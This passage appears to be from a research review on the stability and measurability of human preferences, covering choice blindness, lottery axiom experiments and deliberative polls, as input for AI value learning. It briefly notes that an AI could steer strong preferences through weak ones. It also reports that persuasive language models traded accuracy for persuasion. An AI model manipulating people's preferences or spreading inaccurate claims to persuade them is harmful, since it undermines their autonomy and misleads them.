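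*On intuitional stability* (Wright, 2010) addresses part of this. In two studies, Wright found that judgements about concrete cases were often stable and that people had some introspective awareness of this. This counts against the sceptical argument that people can't tell which of their intuitions are unstable and so can't correct for the instability. The result fits Koriat's finding that people tend to repeat the everyday choices they are confident about, and the near-perfect stability of the uncontroversial kidney pairs. It supports treating a person's uncertainty as a warning sign. It is weaker evidence about the margin, because a person can be certain about a very small difference, such as that between 98 and 103 tokens.

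Noise is less of a problem in these experiments than in a simple retest like Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to two question orders, ordinary wavering should affect both groups equally, so a reliable difference between them reflects a systematic effect of the order. That effect may change the average rating without moving many people across the midpoint, so readers can't tell from averages alone how many verdicts were reversed.

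Some order effects may not be mistakes. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017), Horne and Livengood argue that the usual argument from order effects to unreliable intuitions depends on an ambiguous principle. On one reading the evidence for order effects is good but the principle is false, and on the other the evidence is weak. A person may judge the second case differently because the first drew her attention to something relevant, which is ordinary learning. Her changed answer could be the better one, and a margin that prevented the change would get in the way of learning. It is more troubling if two people consider the same cases and reach different views because they saw them in a different order.

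How a researcher asks for a judgement can matter as much as the order of the questions. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants in total. They found that which of two actions people judge more moral in a sacrificial dilemma can depend on the method of asking. People should rank the actions the same way whether they rate them or choose between them, and whether they consider them together or separately. When they don't, a margin computed from ratings may predict the wrong choice.

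Even what people call most important can depend on the format of a question, because a strong preference can't affect an answer if it doesn't come to mind. Schuman and Presser reported in 1981 on a survey question about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When a list of answers included "to think for themselves", 61.5% of people picked it, but only 4.6% of those who answered in their own words said something similar. Many of those who gave their own answers probably did not think of it, or thought it too obvious to mention. The list is unlikely to have made people value independent thinking so much more.

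### Defending a choice one never made

A false report about a person's own choice influences preferences much more strongly than a decoy or a change of order. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reviews experiments that use a technique from card magic. A participant sees photographs of two faces and points to the more attractive one. The experimenter secretly switches the photographs, hands over the rejected one as if it were the chosen one, and asks the participant to explain the choice. In the great majority of these trials, participants did not notice the switch. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness. Supermarket customers were similarly unlikely to notice when they sampled a jam or tea they had just rejected, even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple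 and grapefruit.

The false feedback also affected later choices. When participants saw the same pairs of faces a second time, they repeated their original choice in 93% of the ordinary pairs but only 56% of the switched ones. They also gave higher ratings to the faces they had been led to think they preferred, including at the end of the experiment, when the faces appeared one at a time.

As a rough estimate, if all the pairs were alike, 93% agreement between two rounds would correspond to a logit margin of about 3.3. To bring agreement down to 56%, the false feedback would have to reduce that margin by about 3, compared with 0.4 for the decoy in the table. The pairs surely differed, and people probably switched more often on the closer ones. Even so, people who would normally have given the same answer twice often reversed it because they believed they had already chosen the other option.

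Participants made choices about hypothetical gambles, then saw their answers highlighted and confirmed or rejected them. Some of the highlighted answers were the opposite of what they had chosen. Few participants noticed. Participants were as satisfied with the altered choices as with their real ones, and their later choices shifted toward the altered ones. For example, someone who had preferred a gamble to a sure loss might later accept the sure loss.

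Johansson and colleagues tested whether the trick would work on firmer convictions. Shortly before the Swedish general election of 2010, they stopped people in the streets of Malmö and Lund. Each person stated how they intended to vote and how sure they were, then gave their views on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenter secretly replaced the answers with a set that favoured the other side and asked the person to explain some of them. The two of them then added up the answers to see which coalition the person seemed to support.

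People noticed only about a fifth of the altered answers. Those who noticed one usually assumed they had misread the question. As a result, 91% accepted a total that placed them on the opposite side from their stated intention. When they reported their voting intention again, 10% had moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, and another 22% had gone from clear support to undecided. A further 10% still supported their coalition but were much less sure.

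Johansson and colleagues conclude that more than half of the participants were open to changing sides. That total includes people who were undecided both before and after, and people whose confidence fell but whose vote did not change. Only about a third abandoned a clear preference, so most people who accepted the false total did not switch. Politeness may explain why some participants didn't object to the altered sheet, but it doesn't easily explain why they changed their vote, since repeating the intention they had just stated on the same scale would have been easier.

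Of these experiments, the election study comes closest to testing strong preferences, and its results are mixed. The researchers altered participants' answers on 12 smaller issues, such as the petrol tax, rather than their stated vote. Participants may have held these opinions only weakly, but together the altered answers looked like evidence about their voting preference, which they cared about more. A strong preference can be vulnerable in this way if it rests, or seems to rest, on many weak ones, and an AI system that set out to steer weak preferences could influence strong ones by the same means. To learn whether the strength of the voting preference protected it, researchers would need to compare people who were absolutely sure at the start with those who were only leaning, among participants who accepted the same number of altered answers.

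Johansson and colleagues accept that psychological tricks cannot change some preferences. Their opening example is a comedy routine in which an inquisitor offers heretics "cake or death". The dog owner's refusal of $200 is probably another example. The difficult cases are preferences weaker than the one for cake over death but stronger than a view on a petrol tax, and the experiments do not show how strong a preference must be to resist manipulation.

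They also describe research on pain in which people's preferences kept the same order, but the margins between them changed. People with a fixed sum of money consistently paid more to avoid the worse of two pains. But the amount they would pay to avoid a particular pain depended on how much money they had and which other pain it was compared with, so someone might offer 20 pence to avoid a pain and 40 pence to avoid the same pain a few minutes later. A value learner that used these payments to measure the strength of preferences would rank the pains correctly but misjudge the margins between them.

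### Whether choosing creates a preference

Psychologists have long believed that choosing between two things changes how much people like them. In the classic experiment, which Brehm published in 1956, participants rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen object's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. If choosing has this effect, a person who picks Lisbon on a whim over a city they like about as much would come to prefer Lisbon by a wider margin and might then choose it consistently.

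The economist Keith Chen objected that the design can produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences change. Researchers usually excluded participants who rated A above B but then chose B, reasoning that they had no stable preference. In Brehm's study this removed 21% of the participants. Researchers then compared the remaining participants with a control group that rated the objects twice without choosing, so no one in the control group could be excluded this way.

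Suppose each group has 100 people, who all rate A one point above B at first. Ratings are noisy, and 80 of the 100 actually prefer A by two points, while 20 prefer B by two points. If everyone's second rating is accurate, the average gap in the control group will be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points. In the group that chooses between A and B, the 20 people who prefer B will choose it, and the researchers will exclude them. The average gap among the rest will be 2 points. It is larger because the exclusion leaves only people who preferred A all along, not because choosing changed their preferences.

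Two kinds of experiment avoid the problem. In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter decides which choices to reverse, and people come to favour the option they had rejected. If choosing had only revealed an existing preference, their later ratings should have favoured the option they had originally chosen.

Sharot and colleagues used what Johansson and colleagues call a blind choice. Participants rated holiday destinations, then chose between two equally rated ones that supposedly flashed on a screen too quickly to see. The screen actually showed nonsense words, so the choice could not reflect their preferences. Participants then learned which destination they had "chosen", and later rated it higher than before. Their ratings of the rejected destination did not fall, which suggests that the effect is weaker than the classic experiments implied.

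Chen's objection therefore undermines much of the older evidence that people adjust their preferences to fit what they believe they chose, but the blind choices show that people do this when they start with almost no preference between the options. This makes it harder to infer how strong a preference is from how stable it is. A preference may begin as a tie, get settled by a decoy or the order of two questions, and then become consistent because the person remembers having chosen it.

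How long such preferences last is less certain. Participants in the election study reported their new voting intentions during the same short encounter, and the face experiment ended with the second set of ratings. Johansson and colleagues quote the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson's view that preferences created by context and framing "often leave no trace" in later decisions, and call for studies that follow people for longer.

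## Lottery choices reconsidered against people's own principles

The Swedish voters reconsidered answers that an experimenter had secretly altered. Economists have also run experiments without this deception, in which people see their real choices, learn that some conflict with a principle, and can revise any of them. If strong preferences withstand this kind of reflection better than weak ones, people should mostly revise the choices where they only slightly preferred one option and keep the rest.

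### A rule that many people break

Expected utility theory rests on axioms, or basic rules of consistency. The axiom people most famously break is independence. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory, broke it himself when he first saw two choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Savage later presented these choices as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
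|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They then choose D over C, because an 11% chance feels much like a 10% chance and the prize is five times as large. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they can't be a reason to prefer either option. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Anyone who prefers A should therefore prefer C.

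In general, independence requires that if a person prefers lottery p to lottery q, she still prefers p after both are mixed with a third lottery r in the same proportion:

p ≻ q implies λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r

Here λ is the chance of playing p or q instead of r, which is 11% in Savage's table. Expected utility theory also implies that A beats B by the same margin as C beats D. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, that margin is 0.11·u($500,000) − 0.10·u($2,500,000). If people only made random errors, and made them equally often on both choices, they would choose B and C about as often as A and D. Choosing A and D is much more common, so random error can't be the whole explanation.

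When Savage saw the table, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *On rereading Savage* (2021) presents the episode as evidence that axioms can correct a person's preferences, but also raises the option of changing the axioms instead.

### Endorsing a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people react as Savage did. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six axioms drawn as rules about coloured circles that stood for lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine a choice or to choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. The study also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the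 opposites about 10% of the time. For the independence axiom, the figures were 83% and 14%.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices of the kind where people often break the axioms. Endorsing a rule did not help them follow it. They broke a rule 30% of the time when they had endorsed it and 24% of the time when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Three quarters of those who endorsed independence broke it at least once.

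Finally, participants saw each endorsed rule next to the choices that conflicted with it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change neither.

| Rule broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
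| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| All opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Transitivity forbids circular preferences. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is separate from the independence axiom despite its name, requires that a person's choice stay the same when an option she did not choose is removed. In the few remaining cases, people made other changes.

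Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a choice as a mistake if the person changed it to fit the axiom. The conflicts people left alone are harder to interpret, and fatigue may explain some of them. In a version of the experiment where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 65% at the last.

People may also change their choices to appear consistent. The opposite rules help gauge this pressure, since someone who only wanted to look consistent would follow a silly rule as readily as a sensible one. When laboratory participants resolved a conflict, they changed their choices 79% of the time for the axioms and 36% of the time for the opposite rules.

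The results for independence alone are much weaker. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. Online participants were less attentive, which may have hidden a real difference, but these data give little reason to think people see violations of independence in particular as mistakes.

### Second thoughts about retirement

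Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had 596 Cornell students choose between hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year from age 65. In the basic problem, a student chooses a safe or a risky investment at age 35. If she takes the risk, she chooses again at 50 between a safe option and a further risk. The researchers presented such choices in seven ways, for example as a chain of 50% chances or as a single lottery with the chances multiplied out. Under expected utility theory, a student should make the same choice in all seven.

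Independence is hard to grasp without training, so the researchers broke it into six simpler principles. When two choices conflicted, they showed students both on a computer and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could keep both answers, change either one, or swap them.

Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned and repeated the procedure. Over the two sessions, they revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs they saw. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

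Students were also asked to reconsider some pairs that were already consistent, and they revised only 1.9% of these, so merely being asked to think again did not make them change their answers. This check can't rule out pressure to appear consistent, because those pairs contained no inconsistency to remove. Comparing the two sessions is more informative. If students had removed conflicts arbitrarily, their final choices should have agreed between sessions no better than their initial ones. Agreement rose from 68.1% to 72.2%, a small but reliable improvement.

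One kind of inconsistency was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Some students made a different choice at age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down the safe investment. Benjamin and colleagues think this may reflect a real preference.

Students' revised choices were slightly riskier on average. But when the researchers fitted a model that separates risk aversion from noise, they found no systematic change in average risk aversion, while the variance of the noise fell by about 70%. Both results make sense if most students preferred the riskier options from the start and had sometimes chosen the safer ones by mistake. The researchers caution that this conclusion depends on the model being right.

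In the model, the margin corresponds to the distance between a student's risk aversion and the level at which she would be indifferent between the two investments. A 70% fall in the variance of the noise nearly doubles the ratio of this distance to the noise's standard deviation. A student who would have picked her preferred investment 84% of the time would now pick it 97% of the time. For a closer choice, the figure would rise from 60% to 68%, and for a lopsided one, from 98% to almost 100%. On this account, reflection helps people express the preferences they already have, and it helps most when the margin is moderate.

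### Mistakes or intentions?

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) adapted Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Among the axiom violations they could clearly interpret, roughly 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They could classify almost half of the participants, of whom 24% never broke an axiom, 24% made occasional mistakes and 52% intentionally broke at least one axiom.

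The study tested four axioms, including branch independence but not the full independence axiom. Branch independence requires that a person's choice stay the same when an outcome shared by both options is replaced with another shared outcome. In Savage's table, this replacement happens on tickets 12 to 100.

Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules, because sensible rules may look more attractive next to silly ones. Initial endorsement then ranged from about 40% to above 80%, depending on the axiom. They also let people revise whether or not they had endorsed the axiom, and showed all the choices related to an axiom together, including those that did not conflict with it. Perhaps most importantly, they used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. One of their choices looked like this:

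| Option | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better by the axiom of stochastic dominance. However, someone who chooses the first has a 20% chance of winning nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might choose the second on purpose, and in an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of people chose it.

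The average payoffs differ by only 36 cents, so someone who doesn't care about regret may be nearly indifferent and see little point in revising. Herweg and colleagues classify a violation as intentional if the person keeps it and does not endorse the axiom at the end, so some of the violations they call intentional could reflect near-indifference.

Including people who hadn't endorsed an axiom can't explain the whole difference. In the Ohio laboratory, people changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%, so about 22% of the violations in the conflicts they resolved look intentional. Over 85% of the participants who broke an axiom had endorsed it. Even if every violation by the others was intentional, the share would rise only to about 40%, well short of 70%. The choice of lotteries and the lower endorsement rates probably explain much of the rest.

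*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), a replication using Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, suggests that the answer also depends on the axiom. It reproduced the main results, then examined each axiom separately. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives were the only axioms for which people changed their choices more readily to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. There was no robust difference for the other four, including independence. Some of these comparisons are very weak because few people had endorsed the opposite rules. For one axiom, there were only seven conflicts between people's choices and an opposite rule they had endorsed.

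Bayle and colleagues tested only one axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, in a new online experiment with 451 people. They found the original pattern again, but with smaller effects. People break this axiom when a decoy changes their choice, so the result fits Gaudeul and Crosetto's finding that decoys lose much of their influence when people have time to revise.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated axioms, even when someone points it out. If so, a person who leaves the conflicting choices unchanged may not have rejected the axiom. But some people do seem to reject an axiom. Bayle and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people kept violating independence even after reading Savage's arguments for it.

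### Three ways to find a mistaken choice

Researchers could settle the dispute more easily if they could identify mistakes without relying on people to revise them. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, who knew the chooser's goals and could pursue them perfectly, would choose differently.

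One method is to ask questions that reveal whether the person has misunderstood the options. Another is to treat low confidence as a sign of a poor decision. The last is to compare risky choices with similar tasks that have no risk and a correct answer. For example, a task might replace an 80% chance of $40 with 80% of $40 for certain. If people undervalue this sure $32 too, trouble with the arithmetic might explain their risky choices better than a dislike of risk does.

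The researchers applied these methods to two common patterns. Many people avoid small risks even when the odds favour them, and many show the common ratio effect, another violation of independence. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30, even though the only difference is that both chances are a quarter of what they were.

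The methods gave conflicting results about whether the two patterns were mistakes. The questions about misunderstandings gave no reason to think either was, while the comparison with risk-free tasks implied that both were. The confidence measure instead cast doubt on choices that did not show these patterns.

None of the methods is reliable enough to settle the matter. The questions about misunderstandings missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in the risk-free tasks. Some people mistook those tasks for risky ones, and the two patterns were much weaker among people who understood them. Low confidence often meant only that someone feared an unlucky outcome or found the options almost equally good, so it may be better evidence that they only slightly preferred one option than that they made a mistake.

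### Were the revised choices close?

None of these experimenters reports first estimating how strongly people preferred one option to the other and then testing which choices they revised, so the evidence that the revised choices were close is indirect.

Breig and Feldman's *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions* (2024) studies a natural setting in which to look for a difference in stability between strong and weak preferences. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions* (2019) describes the design. Participants used a slider to trade a larger prize against a better chance of winning it. They completed 25 such tasks twice and could then revise 36 of their choices. According to Benjamin and colleagues' summary of the results, an index of consistency with expected utility rose from 0.676 to 0.761, where 1 is perfect.

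The plan also reports a pilot with 33 people, whose revised choices gave them 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points more of the maximum available utility, depending on which choices the researchers used to estimate utility. This small gain suggests that most revisions were between lotteries of nearly equal value, though the average could include a few large errors. The gain may also be small because the slider makes it easy to move between similar lotteries.

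In the same pilot, showing people their earlier choice made them about 24 percentage points less likely to change it. So many of the changes made without a reminder were probably new random error, like the inconsistency that appears when researchers repeat a question. Breig and Feldman planned to record how long each decision took, but neither decision time nor the margin was among their planned predictors of revision.

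Nielsen and Rehbeck measured response times at the revision stage of their online experiment. People who changed their choices to fit the independence axiom first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom and 27 seconds for those who left the conflict alone. Those who dropped it may have been nearly indifferent, or confused. These times show how hard people found the revision, but they don't measure how close the original choice was. One participant, however, said the choices that broke the rules were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and had switched them all to follow the rules.

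*An Experimental and Theoretical Investigation of Decision-Making Under Risk* (Lucia, 2024) gives broader support to the idea that people violate the independence axiom mainly on hard choices. Fast and confident choices satisfied the axiom more often. Violations came mostly from people who chose a risky lottery over a sure amount without much confidence. But the experiment does not show whether those people would have changed their minds on reflection.

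When students in the retirement experiment revised an inconsistent pair, 46% of the reasons they gave were that they had made a mistake, 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted, and only 9% that the options were equally good. When they left an inconsistency alone, 25% of the reasons were that the options were equally good. People are more likely to contradict themselves when two options are close, but they also have less reason to correct the contradiction, since they would be happy with either option. So even if close choices cause most inconsistencies, those aren't necessarily the ones people revise most often.

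Indifference does not explain every violation either. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), some people's choices still violated expected utility after they had faced the same choices five times, even when the analysis allowed for indifference.

A better test would record which of two conflicting choices a person gives up. Suppose a student prefers the safe investment by 0.3 units in one version of a problem and the risky one by 2 units in another. If stronger preferences are more stable, she should usually give up the first choice. Researchers could estimate the strength of each preference from separate questions before showing her the conflict.

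### When a large margin comes from an error

A strong preference can rest on a mistaken belief, as with the patient who expected a drug to cure her. Suppose a woman can choose between a certain retirement income of $60,000 a year and an investment that pays $20,000 a year if two coin flips both land tails and $150,000 a year otherwise. She misreads the rules and thinks a single tail would leave her with $20,000.

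She believes that the chance of the bad outcome is 75%, when it is really 25%. If her utility is the logarithm of her income, a standard assumption, the investment as she understands it is worth a sure $33,000 to her, so she rejects it by a wide margin. With the real chances, it is worth a sure $91,000 to her, and she should switch when she sees the chances written out as 75% and 25%.

The margin that governs her choices is the sum of two parts:

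apparent margin = margin without the error + effect of the error

In her case the first part favours the investment, so correcting the error moves her towards the investment by more than the apparent margin. Repeating the question would not reveal the error, because she makes it every time. A researcher who estimated her margin from repeated choices would conclude that she strongly preferred the safe income.

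Something similar may have happened in the retirement experiment, though probably with smaller errors. In one example, 25% of students initially chose a particular investment when they saw the alternatives as a series of chances, and 43% chose it when the chances were already multiplied together. The two shares should have been about the same if noise were the only cause and equally strong in both versions. Among the students who attended both sessions, inconsistencies between the two versions fell from 26.1% to 8.9%. A researcher who used only one version, even repeatedly, could have mistaken the effect of the presentation for a preference.

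## Deliberative polls and protected values

In a deliberative poll, people reconsider their views with others who disagree, unlike the students, who reconsidered their lottery choices alone. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite everyone in it to spend a weekend together. Those who accept receive a briefing with the case for and against each proposal. During the weekend, participants talk in small groups formed at random. Moderators keep the discussion civil, make sure both sides are heard and keep their own opinions to themselves. Each group also agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again. Their answers are confidential and the groups don't have to vote or reach a consensus, so participants have little reason to go along with the group.

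Organisers usually run deliberative polls to learn what the public would think if it knew more. They also know which arguments people heard between the two sets of answers, information that the panel studies lack.

### A familiar issue and an unfamiliar one

Participants in a deliberative poll do more than join organised discussions. For example, they read a briefing and talk to friends about the coming event. To isolate the effect of the discussions, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, built an experiment into a poll in the New Haven area of Connecticut in March 2002. They interviewed 1,032 residents by telephone, and 133 of them came for the weekend. The participants discussed whether to expand passenger service at the local airport and whether towns should share some of the property tax they collect from new businesses.

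Eight groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon. The other eight did the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire between the two sessions, when each half had discussed only one topic.

| Average attitude (−1 to 1) | Before the weekend | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing, discussed first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
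| Tax sharing, discussed second | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Airport, discussed first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport, discussed second | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

A positive number for tax sharing means people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to leaving each town in control of its own revenue. For the airport, it means they preferred expanding the service to ending it.

Opinions on tax sharing hardly moved until people discussed it, and then the average changed sides. Both halves of the sample had become slightly less favourable to airport expansion by the second questionnaire, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Most of the change on the airport probably came from the briefing and from conversations at home.

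Farrar and colleagues think the airport discussions had less effect because people had already done much of their thinking. In the year before the poll, the region's biggest daily newspaper ran 74 articles about airport expansion and mentioned tax sharing seven times. At the start, participants also correctly answered 39% of the factual questions about the airport and 25% of those about tax sharing, though each topic had only two questions.

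The size of the starting margin could explain the result equally well. The average attitude to the airport began at 0.54, and the average attitude to tax sharing began at −0.12, which is close to a tie. The more familiar issue also had the wider margin, so comparing only these two issues can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the margin.

Discussion also changed how people arranged the options. The four options for tax revenue can be placed on a line from full local control to compulsory sharing. People have single-peaked preferences if they have a favourite option on that line and like the others less the further they are from it. The largest group of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along a common line grew from 52% to 80% for tax sharing, and from 77% to 81% for the airport. Some of the change on tax sharing, the unfamiliar topic, may therefore have come from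 people working out what the options were rather than giving up a settled view.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of this event, called America in One Room. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. A control group of 844 people from the same survey panel rated them over about the same period, without a briefing or organised discussion.

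On 26 of the proposals, at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. Fishkin and colleagues suspected that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's case, and expected them to shift once they had to. There were good reasons to expect the opposite. People tend to look for flaws in arguments they dislike and accept the ones they like without scrutiny, and an earlier study had found that discussion made participants with extreme views more extreme.

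The two parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group. Some shifts were very large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government fund for each newborn child, fell from 62% to 21%.

These results don't fit well with the explanation from New Haven, since few issues in American politics get more coverage than immigration. Farrar and colleagues had allowed for an exception when public debate on an issue is bad enough. Familiarity may then leave many people entrenched far from the view they would hold with full information, they wrote, and shifting them might take far longer than a weekend. In Dallas, people shifted within a weekend, at least in the opinions they gave on the last day.

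### The participants who started at the ends of the scale

Among people who began at 0 or 10, the gap between the parties narrowed on all 26 proposals. That count proves little by itself, since regression to the mean would pull such extreme answers inward anyway. Comparing these people with their party as a whole helps to show when regression was not the only cause.

| Proposal and party | Party average, before → after | Average of those who began at the end of the scale, before → after |
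|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees (Republicans) | 7.05 → 4.72 | 10 → 6.49 |
| Baby bonds (Democrats) | 6.82 → 3.51 | 10 → 4.56 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement (Republicans) | 4.24 → 6.15 | 0 → 5.05 |
| Tax capital gains like wages (Democrats) | 6.35 → 6.49 | 10 → 7.77 |
| Expand oil and gas production (Republicans) | 7.0 → 6.5 | 10 → 8.85 |

On capital gains, Democrats who began at 10 dropped more than two points, yet the party average barely changed, so other Democrats must have moved up. Noise would produce the same pattern. Some Democrats may have been persuaded in each direction, but the averages are not evidence of that.

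On the refugee proposal, by contrast, Republicans who began at 10 ended at 6.49, below their party's starting average of 7.05. The same thing happened with baby bonds and the trade agreement. Noise can move extreme answers back towards the party's original average, but it would not normally move them past it. On refugees, the Republican average fell by 2.33 points, and the average among those who began at 10 fell by 3.51. The extra 1.18 points may well be regression to the mean, but there is no sign that people at the end of the scale resisted the arguments that moved everyone else.

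The control group provides a more general check, because its extreme members are subject to the same regression. On all 26 proposals, the gap between people at opposite ends narrowed significantly more among those who had deliberated than in the control group. The comparison assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be easier to persuade than people who only fill in questionnaires, and Farrar and colleagues concede that similar comparisons in earlier polls are less conclusive than ones based on random assignment.

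Many of these participants softened their views without changing sides. The share of Republicans who rated repeal of the Affordable Care Act (the health insurance law known as Obamacare) a 10 fell from 48% before the weekend to 22% afterwards. But those who had begun at 10 still averaged 7.35, well on the side of repeal. This partly fits the formula for later choices, which predicts that a large starting margin will keep people on the same side after a push of two or three points. On baby bonds, the push exceeded five points, and a large starting margin was not enough.

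An extreme rating is also only a rough guide to how much someone cares. Fishkin and colleagues point out that "strongly" in their scale refers to how extreme a rating is, not to attitude strength as psychologists define it. A Republican might choose 10 because she has thought about refugees for years, or because it is plainly the Republican answer. If the weekend mainly moved people who were following their party, the results are weaker evidence about deep convictions than they appear.

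Evidence on whether the changes lasted is mixed. Fishkin and colleagues say in a footnote that some effects dissipated, and teaching material from PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, includes a question about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". However, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that participants and controls still differed a year later in both their voting intentions and their actual votes. The article's explanation is greater political engagement, which could last even if opinions on particular proposals did not. A return to old opinions would fit the settled dispositions that Kiley and Vaisey found in panel surveys. It would also mean that the weekend's arguments had a strong but temporary effect, so a value learner that recorded participants' preferences on the Sunday would have recorded ones they soon dropped.

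### New facts or new values

A person can change her mind about a policy without changing her values. Suppose a voter judges a $15 minimum wage by taking the benefit to people's pay, which she puts at 6, and subtracting the harm from lost jobs, which she puts at 2, for a margin of 4 in favour. If she learns that many more jobs would disappear in poor rural areas and raises her estimate of the harm to 7, the margin becomes −1, even though she weighs pay and jobs as she did before. Her values would have changed if she had kept her original estimates but come to count lost jobs three times as heavily, which would make the margin 6 − 3 × 2 = 0.

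Something like the first change seems to have happened in Dallas, where Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants worried about imposing a single wage on places with very different conditions. Democrats also worried about how much some of the other proposals would add to the national debt. The shift on immigration is harder to classify. Many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who lacked legal status. Listeners might have learned something about how such people live, come to care more about them, or both.

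The New Haven data suggest that learning facts helped change attitudes. In groups that discussed tax sharing first, correct answers to questions about it rose from 24% to 64% by the second questionnaire, compared with a rise from 27% to 34% in the other groups. Attitudes changed in the same groups and at the same time. But the discussions included both facts and moral appeals, so the data do not show which changed people's minds.

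Farrar and colleagues describe a test that compares how well characteristics such as income and age predict people's opinions before and after deliberation. If deliberation mostly teaches people which policies serve the interests and values they already have, the predictions should become more accurate. If people instead start giving more weight to the public interest, the predictions should become less accurate.

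In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later. It fell even among people who held the belief deeply and considered it important to their identity.

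Political attitudes also shifted in a much larger set of experiments, but more of the change wore off. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues. About two fifths of the shift in attitudes remained after a month. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

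The conspiracy experiment tested factual beliefs rather than values, so it can't show that a strong value would change as a strong belief did. It does show that even a firmly held belief can change, and a preference based on that belief could change with it, like the patient's preference for the drug she thought would cure her. A convincing falsehood would have the same effect.

### Values with an unlimited margin

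Some people say that no argument of this kind could move them, because no benefit would be large enough. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people refuse to trade off against others, especially against money. A person with a protected value for old-growth forest holds that nobody should cut it down, whatever the gain. She claims that her margin, m, is infinite.

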